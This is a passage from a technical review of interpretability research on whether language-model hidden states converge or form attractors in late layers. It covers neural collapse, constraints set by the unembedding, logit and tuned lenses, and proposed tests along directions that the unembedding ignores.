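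Chytas and Singh used whole questions and requests instead of single words. For fictional worlds, they took seven prompts each about *The Lord of the Rings*, Narnia, *Star Wars* and *Harry Potter*, and plotted the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B with t-SNE. This method draws high-dimensional points in a plane and keeps near neighbours together, but it does not preserve cluster sizes or the distances between clusters. The four worlds formed separate clusters at layer 24 of 32, and the other topics did so at layers between 18 (literature) and 27 (natural languages).

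These depths differ between models. In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, the literature clusters appeared at layer 23 and the programming clusters at layer 22. The literature clusters are therefore clearest at 82 percent of the depth in Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 56 percent in the other model.

Chytas and Singh chose each layer by a rule much like the convergence index. For every layer, they computed the average distance between the mean states of different concepts, subtracted the average distance of prompts from their own concept's mean, and took the layer with the highest result. This score has the same weakness as the index, since it can rise when the concepts move apart, even if the prompts within each concept don't move closer together. The rule also creates a problem for the word "attractor", because states that had reached an attractor should stay there. If layer 18 has the highest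 score for literature, the literature prompts are less well separated at every later layer.

The number of clusters also depends on how finely one divides the states. English sentences from two datasets formed two clusters, and Python programs split into object-oriented and procedural ones. Arithmetic prompts at layer 16 clustered first by the number of digits and then by whether they involved addition or subtraction. Chytas and Singh interpret this nesting as a sign of fractal attractors, which repeated contractive maps can produce. But any data with nested categories would also form nested clusters if similar inputs had similar states.

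Their more formal argument relies on an affine map $v \mapsto Mv + t$ that they fitted for each concept. The fitting procedure allows only contractive matrices $M$, so repeating the map always leads to a single fixed point. The fit will therefore produce an attractor from any data.

The fit can even look good when the real layers expand distances. Suppose three prompts have the one-dimensional states 1, 2 and 3 at layer 0 and 10, 12 and 14 at the later layer. All distances have doubled, and the exact map is $x \mapsto 2x + 8$, which the constraint forbids. The permitted map $x \mapsto 0.99x + 10.02$ gives 11.01, 12.00 and 12.99, all within about 1 of the true values. On a plot where the next concept lies at 40, the predicted points would fall within the cluster. To test for contraction, one would have to drop the constraint, fit the map to far more prompts than the state has dimensions, and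 check whether the best $M$ still shrinks distances.

Chytas and Singh also cite practical successes. In one, they averaged the layer-24 states of questions about a fictitious author and blocked any answer whose state had a high enough cosine similarity to that average. When the model had to withhold the smallest set of authors, the overlap of its answers with the forbidden text fell from 97.7 to 0.5, and its score on other questions stayed at 62.7. In another, they subtracted the average state of toxic texts at layer 16, which lowered a toxicity score from 71.6 to 37.7.

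These applications use only the averages, not the fitted map or its fixed point, so their success shows that the clusters are separable and that the differences between them affect the output. If the spread of each author's questions tripled over some layers while the distance between the authors' clusters grew tenfold, the blocking method would work better than before, although no two questions had moved closer together.

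One of their checks suggests that topic and output overlap in these data. They put the average hidden state for each fictional world through the model's final linear layer. The *Harry Potter* average favoured the tokens "wizard" and "Hogwarts", and the *Lord of the Rings* average favoured "Tolkien" and "Auckland". Prompts about one world make that world's vocabulary more likely, so a cluster of such prompts at layer 24 may already partly reflect similar predictions.

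Code rewritten without changing what it does is a cleaner case of shared meaning. *TokDrift* (2025) changed the naming style or spacing of programs and compared the hidden states of Qwen-32B before and after. The cosine similarity was almost zero at the first layer, rose and levelled off in the middle layers, and dropped again at the last. For a few spacing changes, it stayed low throughout. There is no baseline from unrelated code, so anisotropy could explain part of the rise. The drop at the last layer is easier to explain, since a program in a different naming style also needs different tokens to continue it. If the rise reflects convergence by meaning, that convergence happens in the middle layers, and the last layer partly reverses it.

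### Grouping prompts by output

The simplest way to group states by output is to collect all positions in running text that have the same next token. This idea comes from research on image classifiers. When a classifier trains until its error is close to zero, the final-layer states of all images with the same label gather at one point, which researchers call neural collapse.

Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, looked for the same effect in 230 small language models trained on simple children's stories. For each token, they measured how widely the top-layer states just before it were scattered, relative to the distances between the average states for different tokens. This relative scatter was lower in larger models and in models trained for longer. It cannot fall to zero, because one context can have several continuations. For example, more than half of the stories begin with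 "Once upon a time", but only about three quarters of these continue with a comma.

In larger models, most of the scatter remains. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, took states from the second-to-last layer of 14 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, run on encyclopedia text, and grouped them by next token. In 13 of the models, between 79 and 91 percent of the variance was within these groups. The share was 90.5 percent in GPT-2 Small and 80.2 percent in Qwen2.5-1.5B, two of the models that Pandey and colleagues tested.

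These shares translate into distances. The mean squared distance between two states is twice their variance, so

$$\frac{\text{distance between states with the same next token}}{\text{distance between any two states}} = \sqrt{\text{share of variance within tokens}},$$

where both distances are root mean squares. The ratio is 0.95 for GPT-2 Small and 0.90 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Two contexts with the same next token are therefore only 5 to 10 percent closer together than two arbitrary contexts. This rules out the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which late states sit close to one point per next token.

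Abrahao's result doesn't rule out weaker versions of the contraction claim. Abrahao grouped states by the token that actually came next in the text, which may differ from the token the model predicted. For example, the text may continue with "Paris" where the model gave most of its probability to "the". Such cases mix different predictions in one group and make the grouping look weaker than it is. The comparison also covers only a single layer, so it can't show whether the distances were rising or falling.

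Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, avoided both problems by grouping questions by the answer the model itself gave and tracking their hidden states through every layer. The questions were based on 2,256 facts from the database Wikidata and had only 62 possible answers (24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports), so many questions shared each answer. "Argentina", for example, could be the answer to a question about a person's citizenship, a town's location or a film's origin. Rana tested two Llama models (with 8 and 1 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and recorded the state at the last position of each prompt.

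For each answer and layer, Rana computed a centroid by averaging the states of all training questions to which the model gave that answer. Rana then counted how often the state of a question about other people, places or films was closer to the centroid of its own answer than to that of any other answer of the same kind. Rana first whitened the states so that a few dimensions with large values would not dominate the distances.

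In each model this share jumped at one layer:

| Model | Layer of the jump | Nearest to own answer, one layer before | At the jump | At the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 of 32 | 32% | 71% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20 of 28 | 28% | 67% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26 of 42 | 35% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 of 16 | 35% | 74% | 86% |

The share was 6 to 8 percent with shuffled answers, and 11 to 18 percent using only the spelling of the question, without the model. The jump was much smaller for sports (7 to 19 percentage points) than for countries, cities and languages (41 to 52). It fell in the last third of the layers only in Qwen2.5, but the share kept rising after the jump in all four models.

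Several checks show that the centroids depend on the answer and not the form of the question. At 90 percent of the depth, centroids from one type of question, such as citizenship, identified the answers to other types in 76 to 91 percent of cases. Centroids from plain questions worked just as well on reworded ones. When two models gave different answers to a question, each model's state was nearer the centroid of its own answer in 66 to 88 percent of cases. Rana also removed the unembedding directions for the 62 answer names from every state, and the results barely changed. The grouping is therefore more than the final scores appearing early, although Rana points out that a state could encode a plan to say "Argentina" without using that word's output direction.

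States can be matched to their nearest centroid without being close together, so Rana also measured how tightly they cluster. The paper defines tightness as the average squared distance of the centroids from their common centre, divided by the average squared distance of the questions from their own centroid. Rana calculated it without whitening the states. Tightness rose 16- to 25-fold from the layer where it was lowest to the layer where it was highest. Because tightness is a ratio of squared distances, this means the centroids moved four to five times farther apart relative to the scatter around them.

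The ratio can't show whether the scatter shrank or the centroids separated, but another measurement in the same paper helps. At 20 percent of the depth, the distance between the centroids of a wrong answer and the right one was 3 to 5 percent of the length of a state. At 90 percent of the depth it was 42 to 49 percent, so it had grown at least eightfold relative to the length of the states. The tightness values imply that it grew at most fivefold relative to the scatter. The scatter must therefore have grown too, by a factor of about 1.6 or more relative to the length of the states, and by more than that in raw distance if the states also lengthened.

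This estimate is rough, because tightness covers all answers and the second measurement covers only pairs that the models confused. Such pairs may start unusually close together and separate faster than the rest. If the estimate is even roughly right, the region for each answer spread out, and the gaps between regions grew faster. Questions with the same answer did not move closer together, in raw distance or in angle, so "converge" is misleading and "separate by answer" would be more accurate.

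*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports a smaller result from Llama 3 8B that fits this interpretation. The prompts shared a template but had different subjects. When the model recalled information about the subject, the last-token states began to separate in the middle layers, and their average cosine similarity fell to about 0.2 by layer 25. When the model had no information about the subject and made up an answer, the states stayed tightly clustered, probably because the shared template dominated them and later layers added little that was specific to the subject. A cluster in the late layers can therefore also mean that the model has retrieved nothing that distinguishes the prompts.

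Rana also tested whether the model uses the centroids. For questions the model had answered wrong, Rana took the right answer's centroid minus the wrong answer's centroid and added the result to the state at one layer. At 90 percent of the model's depth, this produced the right answer in 83 to 97 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 4 percent for a random move of the same length. Adding the difference before the jump almost never worked. So after the jump, the difference between two centroids carries the answer. But Rana recorded only the replies, not the paths of the moved states, so we can't tell whether later layers moved a state the rest of the way toward a centroid.

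### Crossing topic with output

Rana's questions come close to separating output from topic, but they do not fully succeed. A footballer from Argentina, a town in Argentina and an Argentine film all have the same answer, and they also all have to do with Argentina. Their states could gather because the model is about to write "Argentina" or because it has recognised an Argentine subject. Telling these apart requires prompts in which each topic occurs with each output:

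| | Output "Mars" | Output "Neptune" |
|---|---|---|
| Roman gods | The name of the Roman god of war is | The name of the Roman god of the sea is |
| Planets | The name of the red planet is | The name of the outermost planet is |

Prompts in the same row share a topic, and prompts in the same column share an output. All four end in the same word, so differences in the last token can't explain the grouping. A real experiment would need many topics, many outputs and several wordings for each combination.

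The distances between such prompts can be split into their causes. At a given layer, let $T$ be the distance that a change of topic adds between two states, $O$ the distance that a change of output adds, and $s$ the scatter between different wordings of the same prompt. If the shifts for topic and output are at right angles and do not depend on each other, the mean squared distances are

$$
\begin{aligned}
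\text{same topic, same output:} \quad & 2s^2\\
\text{same topic, different output:} \quad & O^2 + 2s^2\\
\text{different topic, same output:} \quad & T^2 + 2s^2\\
\text{different topic, different output:} \quad & T^2 + O^2 + 2s^2
\end{aligned}
$$

There are four distances and three unknowns, so one can also check whether the assumptions hold. If they do, the middle two distances should have the same sum as the other two.

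The hypotheses make different predictions. If later layers move all prompts with the same output to one region, $T$ and $s$ should shrink with depth while $O$ does not. If the regions belong to topics, $O$ and $s$ should shrink while $T$ does not. If the groups only separate, as seems to happen for answers in Rana's data, $O$ should grow and nothing needs to shrink. If the layers add the same vector to every state, the three raw distances stay the same but all angular distances fall. If $T$ shrinks only in the final layer, the output layer's requirements are enough to explain it, but a decline that starts ten layers earlier would need another explanation.

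Prompts with the "same output" may share only their most likely next token. For example, prompts about the god of war and the red planet may both have "Mars" as the top token, but the second most likely could be "Ares" for one and "Jupiter" for the other. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) proves a theorem about an idealised model that can place its final states freely. In the limit, the final states for contexts with the same set of possible next tokens point in the same direction, even if the probabilities of those tokens differ. The prompts in a column should therefore match in all their plausible continuations, not only the top one.

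None of the studies described so far used this design, but Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, came closest. They used 9,181 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, which covers 57 subjects. The model answers each question with a letter from A to D. A question about law and one about chemistry can both have the answer B, so the letter gives almost no information about the subject. At each layer, they used an algorithm to find dense clusters among the last-token states, then scored how well the clusters matched the subjects and, separately, the letters. A score of 0 means the match is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

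Clusters by subject appeared early. With five worked examples in the prompt, the score for subjects reached 0.82 in Llama 3 8B at about layer 3 of 32, and 0.72 in Llama 3 70B and 0.63 in Mistral 7B, also in early layers. Without examples, the score stayed below 0.27. Shared text may explain part of this difference. The example set has only five examples per subject, so if each question received examples from its own subject, all prompts on that subject contained the same five. After the middle of the network, the number of clusters in Llama 3 8B fell from 60–70 to 10–20.

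Clusters by letter appeared only in the second half of the network, and not in every model. After fine-tuning on such questions, the score for letters rose to about 0.25 in Llama 3 8B, 0.2 in Mistral 7B and 0.45 in Llama 3 70B. With examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, it stayed below 0.05 in the two smaller models and reached 0.35 to 0.40 in the largest. Llama 3 8B can therefore do well on these questions without gathering its late states into one dense cluster per letter. According to Doimo and colleagues, this is because a state only has to lie on the correct side of the boundary between two letters, and it stays close to that boundary when the model's prediction is uncertain.

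Rana found sharp grouping by answer in a model of the same size, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two methods measure different things. Rana's measure counts a state as grouped if its nearest centroid is the right one, however wide the scatter. Doimo and colleagues looked for dense clusters separated by sparser regions, which is closer to what a set of attractors would produce. By that stricter standard, late clusters by output are found only in fine-tuned or very large models. Letters and country names may also behave differently, since a letter has no meaning of its own that the model could have represented earlier.

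Two experiments with small transformers separated meaning from output exactly. The first, in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), trained a transformer on sequences from a simple random source with hidden internal states. An observer who has read part of a sequence can be in one of 36 states of knowledge about the source, and many of these differ in meaning but lead to the same prediction for the next token. The 36 states could not be recovered from the residual stream just before the unembedding, but a linear fit to several layers together recovered their arrangement almost completely, with an $R^2$ of 0.95, so the earlier layers held distinctions that were lost by the end of the network.

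The second experiment covers the opposite case, in which inputs share meaning but have different outputs. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained models of up to eight layers on inputs that combine one of two colours with one of four shapes. Each of the eight combinations had its own output label, so a red circle and a red square shared a colour but had different labels. Early in training, the last-layer states of inputs with a shared colour or shape lay closer together. After long training, larger models moved toward an arrangement that depended only on the label, with all eight labels equally far apart. Grouping by label was generally strongest near the output, while grouping by shared attributes could remain visible in earlier and middle layers.

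Both toy results are consistent with Doimo and colleagues' finding that meaning shapes the earlier layers and output shapes the later ones. In the crossed design, $O$ should therefore overtake $T$ somewhere past the middle of a network. That could happen because $T$ shrinks or only because $O$ grows, and only a shrinking $T$ would be contraction. Doimo and colleagues' clustering scores don't distinguish the two cases, because they measure which prompts belong together and not how far apart they are.

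## Convergence required by the output layer

Hidden states could converge in late layers without any attractor, because similar predictions require similar final states. How similar the states must be depends on what the predictions have in common. If two prompts lead the model to assign the same probability to every token, their final states must normally be the same, but the states can be far apart if only the most likely token matches.

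### Equal probabilities

Let $a$ and $b$ be the final states of two prompts after the last normalisation, and let $W$ be the unembedding, so that the scores are $Wa$ and $Wb$. Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax unchanged, and any other change in the scores alters the probabilities. The prompts therefore have equal probabilities exactly when

$$W(a-b) = c\,\mathbf{1}$$

for some number $c$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. Suppose that $W$ is injective, which means that only the zero vector gets a score of zero for every token, and that no vector gets the same nonzero score for every token. Then the equation has only one solution, $a = b$.

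Subtracting the average row of $W$ from each row gives a centred matrix $\bar W$, and the equation becomes $\bar W(a-b)=0$. Both assumptions hold exactly when the smallest singular value of $\bar W$, the smallest factor by which it scales the length of any vector, is above zero. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) use an equivalent condition on the unembedding in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* They argue that GPT-2 satisfies it easily because it has about 50,000 token vectors and far fewer dimensions.

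In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts get different last-token states for all but a negligible set of weights, and that gradient descent does not lead into that set. They also found no two prompts with the same state in billions of comparisons on six models. These results don't rule out contraction, since a distance that halves at every layer never reaches zero. In GPT-2 Small, however, the smallest distance they found between prompts grew with depth, although growth in the states' norms may explain this.

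For nearly equal probabilities, the smallest singular value $\sigma_{\min}$ gives a bound:

$$|a-b| \le \frac{|\bar W(a-b)|}{\sigma_{\min}}.$$

The numerator compares the two lists of log-probabilities after subtracting each list's mean. If every entry then differs by 0.01 across GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, the numerator is about 2.2. With $\sigma_{\min}=1$, the states must lie within 2.2 of each other. With $\sigma_{\min}=0.01$, the limit is 220, which excludes nothing, because two normalised states of 768 numbers can't be more than about 55 apart before the learned scale is applied.

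Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that the singular values of GPT-2 Small's unembedding drop sharply to almost zero around the 755th of 768. A hidden state can therefore move along about a dozen directions with almost no direct effect on any score. The exact theorem may well hold for this model, but its approximate version gives almost no guarantee along those directions.

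Large differences in scores can also produce only small differences in probabilities. If a token's probability falls from one in a million to one in a billion, its log-probability falls by 6.9, but the other probabilities barely change. Two prompts can therefore produce nearly the same distribution by most measures and still differ greatly in how they rank thousands of unlikely tokens.

The derivation covers only the normalised state after the last layer. Before normalisation, two states with the same direction can differ in length by any amount. One layer earlier, two states can differ in any way that the last layer's blocks cancel. Equal outputs therefore don't require states to be similar at layer 25 of 32, and convergence there needs another explanation.

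### A shared top token

Most experiments match prompts on a single token, which is a much weaker condition. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with the vectors (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and two prompts end in the states (3, 0) and (3, 2):

| Final state | Scores | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3, −1.5, −1.5 | 97.8%, 1.1%, 1.1% |
| (3, 2) | 3, 0.24, −3.24 | 93.9%, 5.9%, 0.2% |

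Both states give the first token the highest score, although they are 34 degrees apart. Any state within 60 degrees of (1, 0) does the same, so two such states can be almost 120 degrees apart. In general, token $y$ has the highest score wherever $(w_y - w_v)\cdot a > 0$ for every other token $v$, where $w_v$ is the row of $W$ for token $v$. These conditions describe a cone, because they still hold when $a$ is multiplied by a positive number.

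High confidence doesn't narrow the cone. The states (30, 0) and (30, 20) are 20 apart, yet both give the first token a probability within about a trillionth of 1. Normalisation stops a real model from lengthening the state like this, but lengthening the token vectors has the same effect. Nielsen and colleagues used this in a proof about pairs of models. As the token vectors get longer, the difference between the two models' output distributions shrinks toward zero, while the internal states keep their mismatched arrangement.

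The cone is also convex, so the average of any states inside it is inside it too. If a hundred final states all produce "Argentina", their average does too, however widely the states are scattered. A centroid that produces the right answer is therefore not evidence of a tight cluster, at least at the final layer.

Vision-language models, which take both an image and text as input, can be used to test how much final states differ when the answer is the same. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, asked three of these models for one-word answers to questions such as whether an image contained a blue sphere. They then trained linear classifiers to predict facts about the image from the model's scores for the first word of the answer. The two highest scores, for "yes" and "no", mostly reflected things that affected the answer, such as noise in the image.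 With more of the top scores, the classifiers could also recover the sphere's size and material, which the question had not mentioned. Since the model computes all its scores from the final state, the final states that produce the answer "yes" must also differ by size and material.

### How training pulls states together

Training asks for more than the right cone. The loss at one position is $\ell = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the token that actually came next. Its derivative shows which way a small move of the final state lowers the loss fastest:

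$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a} = w_y - \sum_v p_v w_v.$$

The first term points along the correct token's vector, and the second points away from the current probability-weighted average of all token vectors. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) describes the same mechanism as aligning a hidden state with the correct token's vector and separating it from the other tokens' vectors.

At (3, 2) in the example, this direction is (0.092, −0.050), so the loss falls as the state grows longer and moves closer to the first token's axis. At (3, 0) it is (0.033, 0), which only lengthens the state. If the length is fixed, only moving toward the axis raises the correct token's probability. For a state of length 3.6, that probability is 94 percent at (3, 2) and 99 percent at (3.6, 0). The loss therefore pulls the states of all contexts with the same next token toward one direction, and the pull on each state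 weakens as the correct token's probability rises.

Neural collapse is the end state of this process in image classifiers. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 networks of three architectures on seven image datasets. They trained for 300 passes through the data on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets, continuing long after the networks classified nearly all training images correctly.

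As the states of each class converged towards one point, the class means, measured from their common centre, approached equal lengths and equal pairwise angles, with a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$ for $C$ classes. Each mean lined up with the row of the output matrix for its class, and the networks came to assign each image to the class with the nearest mean. For three classes, the angle between means is 120 degrees, the same as between the three token vectors in the example.

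Theory gives a reason to expect something similar in deep transformers. In *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) proved that when training penalises large weights, the optimal solutions are approximately collapsed, and become more so with depth. Their experiments on image and language datasets also showed more collapse in deeper networks. But the theorem describes the optimum of the training objective, and a language model that has seen most of its data only once may be far from that optimum.

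Collapse on training data does not necessarily carry over to new inputs. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows an image classifier whose states collapse on the training set but not on the test set. Test-set collapse is the relevant kind for attractor studies, because the researchers write their own prompts.

### Why language models collapse only partly

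Language modeling violates the conditions under which neural collapse normally appears. Wu and Papyan list four such conditions for their models, which were trained on children's stories. The equal-angle arrangement is possible only if the number of classes is at most one more than the number of dimensions, but the classes here are 29,233 tokens and the widest model has 1,024 dimensions. Classes should be equally common, but a token occurs 16,000 times on average with a standard deviation of more than 32,000. Similar contexts should have the same label, but they often have different continuations. Training should continue past zero error, but these models were trained for at most ten passes through the data.

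Zhao and colleagues point out that long contexts are almost always unique, so each one occurs with only one next token. These contexts may seem to meet the third condition, but a network that treats similar contexts similarly can't give them unrelated predictions merely because each occurred once. For such contexts, the most plausible counterpart to a class is a set of possible continuations, as in the theorem from *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*.

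Wu and Papyan trained models with widths from 64 to 1,024 and depths from 1 to 12 layers. Increasing width reduced the relative scatter among hidden states with the same next token more than increasing depth did. The predictions of wider and longer-trained models also matched more often those of a rule that picks the token whose mean hidden state is nearest. But even in larger models, these means did not line up with the corresponding unembedding vectors. The pull toward $w_y$ is therefore visible in how the states group, but the states do not, on average, show the alignment that full collapse requires.

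Wu and Papyan's measure of scatter divides the variance within two tokens by the fourth power of the distance between the tokens' means, whereas the standard measure uses the second power. If all states double in length, the variance grows 4-fold and the fourth power 16-fold, so the measure falls to a quarter of its value without any change in shape. Wu and Papyan report that the means lengthen with model width and training, so some of the apparent collapse could be norm growth. Abrahao found that the same version of the measure had produced a false trend of two orders of magnitude in an earlier draft of his own work.

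Abrahao also argues that part of the remaining variance is necessary. Suppose a category contains only two tokens, such as "he" and "she", and context decides between them. Let $\bar q$ be the average probability of the first, $I$ the information that the context gives about the choice, and $R$ an upper limit on the distance between the two unembedding vectors. Then the mean squared distance $D$ of the states from their common mean satisfies

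$$D \ge \frac{16\,\bar q(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\,I.$$

If the two tokens are equally common and context fully determines which one comes next, $I$ is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, and the floor is $2.8/R^2$. There is a floor because a linear output layer can vary the choice only if the state varies. Abrahao found that the inequality held for all 286 token pairs tested in four models, using the variance of the difference between the two scores. The median variance was 21 times the floor, so most of the observed spread comes from something else.

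This floor separates contexts that call for different tokens, as the output layer also requires. It does not explain why states with the *same* next token stay so scattered. A more likely explanation is that these states also hold the rest of the predictive distribution and information that later tokens will need.

Longer training doesn't steadily remove this scatter. Abrahao divided the next tokens into ten broad groups and tracked the share of variance between groups during training in six sizes of Pythia. The share peaked at 15 to 21 percent within the first thousand steps, fell to 5 to 7 percent by mid-training, then partly recovered in four of the six models. In the toy models of Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, grouping by label kept strengthening late in training. With real text, the grouping seems to stop well short of collapse.

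### When the prediction forms

If the output layer causes convergence, the states should draw together as the model settles on its output. A lens is a method for tracking this. The simplest kind, the logit lens, is due to the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2020). It treats a hidden state from an intermediate layer as if it were the final one:

$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{LN}(h^{(l)})\big).$$

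In GPT-2, predictions read from intermediate layers approach the final prediction roughly steadily with depth. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) report in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that early readouts mainly favour common tokens, which later layers replace with tokens that fit the context.

The method can fail when earlier layers represent the same information in different directions. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often the *input* token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the average predictions at most layers differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits, while the final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by 0.0068 bits.

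To correct the logit lens's bias, Belrose and colleagues trained a matrix $A_l$ and a shift $b_l$ for each layer and applied the lens to $A_l h^{(l)} + b_l$. They trained these to match the model's own final distribution rather than the true next token. This tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better at every depth, in models with up to 20 billion parameters. Its predictions typically converged smoothly toward the final output.

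The layer at which a prediction seems to form depends on the choice of lens. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a model completes a phrase with "worst" after "the best of times". With the logit lens, the relevant computation was legible only at layers 9 to 11. With the tuned lens, it appeared at layer 3, although "worst" became the top token only in the last layers. Layer 3 may be too early, because a lens trained to match the final output can itself compute part of the prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that the tuned lens may obscure intermediate steps for this reason.

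Smoothly converging predictions are also weaker evidence of contraction than they seem. They show that one prompt's intermediate predictions approach its final prediction, which must happen by the last layer, but they don't compare different prompts. Even if two prompts have the same prediction at layer 20, their states may be far apart in the cone or along blind directions.

Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance of hidden states, which describes the directions in which the states vary, across layers. It changed gradually through most of the network but often sharply at the final layer. A jump in the distance between hidden states at that layer may therefore occur because the layer reformats them for the unembedding.

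The grouping of states by input also weakens. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) measured the share of a state's nearest neighbours that have the same input word. In the early and middle layers nearly all did, but in the final layers the share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for texts with a varied vocabulary, still hundreds of times higher than chance. Late layers partly undo the grouping by input word while they build another, and two occurrences of the same word may move apart because the model has to predict different continuations for them.

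### What the last layers do

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) proposed that this change of grouping is part of a four-stage sequence. They deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models usually kept 72 to 95 percent of their prediction accuracy, but deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia, while GPT-2 largely kept its predictions.

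In their account, the first layers combine tokens into words and names, and the next ones build up features of the context. The last two stages concern the output. Around the midpoint, *prediction neurons*, which strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, begin to appear in the MLP blocks. As they become more common, the gap between the logit-lens prediction and the final one starts to close quickly. They are most common at about 85 percent of the depth. In the last few layers, *suppression neurons*, which strongly lower the scores of a few tokens, outnumber them. The MLP blocks' output vectors are also longest in these layers.

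Lad and colleagues suggest that this last stage removes features that the model no longer needs and that would add noise to the prediction. If so, late layers would cancel differences between prompts, and raw distances could fall independently of norm growth or a shared vector. This removal of features would be the most direct support in their work for late contraction.

This evidence is indirect. Suppression neurons are identified by their effect on token scores, so finding many of them in late layers shows that these layers revise the prediction, but not that they erase information the output doesn't use. The study did not measure the distance between the hidden states of different prompts. The last stage also doesn't always sharpen the prediction. In some Pythia models, the logit-lens distribution became less certain in the final layers.

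Entropy neurons, which Stolfo and colleagues studied in the final layer, write almost entirely into the blind directions, so they barely change any score directly and act through the last normalisation instead. If the earlier example has a third coordinate that the unembedding ignores, and normalisation scales every state to length 3, the state (3, 0, 0) gives the first token a probability of 98 percent. A neuron that adds 4 to the third coordinate changes the state to (3, 0, 4), which normalisation shrinks to (1.8, 0, 2.4). The first token is still the most likely, but its probability falls to 88 percent. The hidden states of two prompts with the same top token can therefore differ along a blind direction because the model gives that token a higher probability for one prompt than for the other.

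### A rival explanation or a cause

The output requirement is an alternative to the attractor account if the observed convergence goes no further than is necessary to produce the output. The convergence would then appear mainly at the final layer, involve only directions that affect the scores, and be no tighter than the similarity of the predictions requires. It would not show how the layers respond to a disturbance.

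The output layer's requirement could also explain why a network develops attractors. The loss is computed from the final state, but gradients pass back through the residual stream to every layer. A layer that moves many slightly different states toward the direction for "Argentina" makes the prediction more reliable in contexts the model has not seen. Such layers would shrink small differences between states, and this contraction would be real even though the output objective gave rise to it.

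The gradient formula limits how far this second argument goes. Along a perfectly blind direction $u$, the product $u\cdot w_v$ is the same for every token, so

$$u\cdot\Big(w_y-\sum_v p_v w_v\Big)=0.$$

The loss does not directly push a normalised final state along $u$. It may still push earlier states indirectly, because later blocks can respond to directions that the unembedding ignores. A penalty on large weights may reduce the useless differences that a layer writes, but differences already in the residual stream persist until a layer cancels them.

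The full theory of neural collapse predicts more convergence than the output layer requires. If all states for one output converge to a single point, their differences must vanish even in directions that don't affect the output. Contraction in those directions would therefore be evidence for an attractor, or at least complete collapse, over the minimum convergence that the output needs.

### Tests in the blind directions

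The difference between two states can be split along the singular directions $v_i$ of $\bar W$, each with its singular value $\sigma_i$:

$$|a-b|^2=\sum_i \big(v_i\cdot(a-b)\big)^2,\qquad |\bar W(a-b)|^2=\sum_i \sigma_i^2\big(v_i\cdot(a-b)\big)^2.$$

The first sum weights all directions equally, while the second weights them by their effect on the scores. The choice can affect the results. *Everyone Was Right* (2026), a study of how language models represent words, measured the same structure before and after the unembedding and found that differences between parts of speech took up a larger share afterwards.

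An experimenter could follow each term of the first sum through the late layers, for pairs of prompts with the same output and pairs with different outputs. The output requirement is enough to explain the contraction if only the terms with large $\sigma_i$ shrink for the same-output pairs, but not if the terms with small $\sigma_i$ shrink as well. Sorting the directions into many bands by $\sigma_i$ would be better than using a single cutoff, because few models have a clean break between large and small values like the one in GPT-2 Small.

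*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) already divides the directions of the LLaMA2 models into 20 such bands. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the weakest band has 256 of the 5,120 directions. The first token's hidden state contains a very long vector in this band, which serves as a sink for other tokens' surplus attention, and the last few layers erase it. Like a massive activation, this vector would distort an average over all tokens, so the test should leave out the first token.

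For the other tokens, Cancedda swapped parts of the hidden states between unrelated texts. Swapping only the weakest band did little harm to the model's predictions. Ordinary states can evidently differ in that band without much effect on the output, so the output layer gives no strong reason to expect them to converge there. Entropy neurons still complicate this, so the prompts should also match in confidence.

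For layers before the last, the unembedding alone is the wrong measure, because information about the output may still lie in directions that later layers will convert. Replacing $\bar W$ with $\bar W A_l$, where $A_l$ is the tuned lens's matrix for that layer, would partly correct for this. A difference that this product removes could still matter to a later attention or MLP block, so shrinking in such directions would be informative, but a lack of shrinking would not.

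A more decisive experiment would train a small model whose unembedding is fixed to ignore half of the hidden state's coordinates, once with a penalty on large weights and once without. If states that produce the same output converged only in the half that affects the scores, the output requirement would explain the result. If they also converged in the ignored half, but only with the penalty, regularisation would be the likely cause. Convergence in both halves under both conditions would be hard to attribute to the output layer.

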